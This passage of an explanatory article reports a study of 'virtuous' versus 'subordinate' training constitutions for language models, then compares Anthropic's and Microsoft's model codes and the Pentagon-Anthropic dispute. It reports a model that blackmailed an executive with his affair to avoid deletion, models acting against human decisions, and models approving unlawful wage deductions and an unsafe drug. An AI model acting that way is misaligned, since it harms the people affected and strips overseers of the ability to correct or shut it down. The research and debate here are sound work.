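| Gave the worrying answer about a statement | 49.8% | 49.7% | 29.1% |
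| Held on under pressure (1 to 10) | 4.83 | 5.95 | 3.85 |
| Acted against a decision about its work | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| Complied with a harmful request | 11.1% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Issued a harmful approval | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% |

The subordinate model was much easier to control and to misuse. It approved an unlawful deduction from drivers' wages in 70.7 per cent of runs, compared with 4.1 per cent for the virtuous model. Its constitution mentioned only lawful commands, but that qualification did very little to restrain it.

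The results give weaker support to the paper's title. In two of the three tests of resistance, the virtuous Qwen model was no worse than the control. With Mistral-Large, the virtuous constitution reduced the rate of acting against decisions from 51.6 to 42.5 per cent, and the subordinate one reduced it to 20.2 per cent. The clearest evidence that virtue training makes a model more resistant comes from the small Mistral-7B. In a version that Del Pinal and colleagues had already trained to be helpful and harmless, further virtuous training raised the share of worrying answers from 32.3 to 52.9 per cent. Overall, the experiments are stronger evidence that training for subordination reduces resistance than that training for virtue increases it.

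The effect on misuse also varied between models. Mistral-Large issued harmful approvals in 78.2 per cent of runs without a constitution, 63.3 per cent with the virtuous one and 82.9 per cent with the subordinate one. The difference between the subordinate constitution and no constitution could easily be due to chance, perhaps because the model was already so compliant without one. But both of the larger models issued fewer harmful approvals with the virtuous constitution than with the subordinate one.

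"Acting against a decision" includes politely asking someone to reconsider, which a good employee might do, so 51.2 per cent is not a rate of rebellion. Some responses were far worse. In one scenario, where its instructions told it to put business results before ethics, the virtuous Qwen model learned that an executive was about to delete it and anonymously threatened to expose his affair unless he cancelled the deletion. The same model approved the release of a drug with an unresolved safety warning in 48.3 per cent of runs. This is not virtue in Aristotle's sense. The experiments test what a particular constitution does to particular models, and they are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that really was virtuous.

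The wording of the constitution also seems to matter. The researchers replaced the ten virtuous articles with a single instruction, such as "Be virtuous", and trained Qwen again. The retrained model issued harmful approvals about as rarely as before (8.7 per cent), but acted against decisions in only 43.7 per cent of runs, less often than either the model trained on the full constitution or the control. The full constitution included articles on the AI's self-respect and flourishing. If those articles caused the extra resistance, developers might be able to train a model to refuse harmful orders without also teaching it to defend its own position.

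Del Pinal and colleagues include self-respect, however, because future AI systems may have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. They argue that training such systems for subordination could badly harm their well-being. They also worry that human flourishing would depend partly on what a virtuous superintelligence decided, though they don't claim that it would want to hurt anyone.

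### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's code

Developers already have to choose between these approaches when they write down how their models should behave. An aim of Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Del Pinal and colleagues cite the constitution as a reason to take their results seriously. Yet it does not rely on virtue alone. Besides the rule against helping to make weapons of mass destruction, it absolutely prohibits helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power. It also puts preserving human oversight above Claude's broader ethical judgment during the present stage of AI development.

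Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but may not use deception or sabotage to keep people from stopping or retraining it. This avoids much of the tradeoff between resisting misuse and remaining under human control. A malicious user needs the model to act, and it can refuse while still letting a worried developer stop it, which is mainly what the developer needs. The model is still vulnerable to whoever controls its training.

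Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The company's single overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a ranking that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and that any violation of the code counts as a failure. An agent that broke into another company to complete its task would therefore have failed, regardless of its score.

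Microsoft's code still limits obedience. According to ITPro, the company's models must refuse, among other things, to help with biological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive hacking, or manipulate people on a large scale. Microsoft's and Anthropic's documents are closer in practice than their language suggests. They should differ most when someone with proper authority orders something that is wrong but not on the list of prohibitions. Anthropic's approach gives the model more room to decline, whereas Microsoft's ranking gives more weight to the people in charge.

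The companies also disagree about what an AI is. Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status. Microsoft says its AI is not conscious, and The Indian Express quotes it as rejecting the idea that models "might deserve welfare". If Microsoft is right, the harm to the AI that concerns Del Pinal and colleagues disappears, but an obedient system is still just as easy to misuse.

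Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Microsoft has not yet used its draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The virtuous Qwen model shows how far a model's behavior can fall short of a constitution even after training. A rule that people must stay in control also does not specify which people should have that control.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

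Anthropic and the US government are in a legal dispute over limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

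A majority of the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

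An army reasonably fears relying on a tool that might stop working because its manufacturer has changed a rule, and Anthropic reasonably fears supplying an obedient system to a government that might use it to watch its own citizens. Better alignment techniques could make Claude follow either side's limits more reliably, but they can't be used to decide whose limits it should follow.

The government's best argument is that it has more legitimacy, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. But mass surveillance could make a government harder to remove, so there is also a democratic case for limits that the executive can't lift by itself. Congress could write such limits into law, taking the decision away from both the company and the Pentagon. The law would restrain an AI directly only if the system refused unlawful orders from officials otherwise entitled to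 command it, which the subordinate Qwen model often failed to do.
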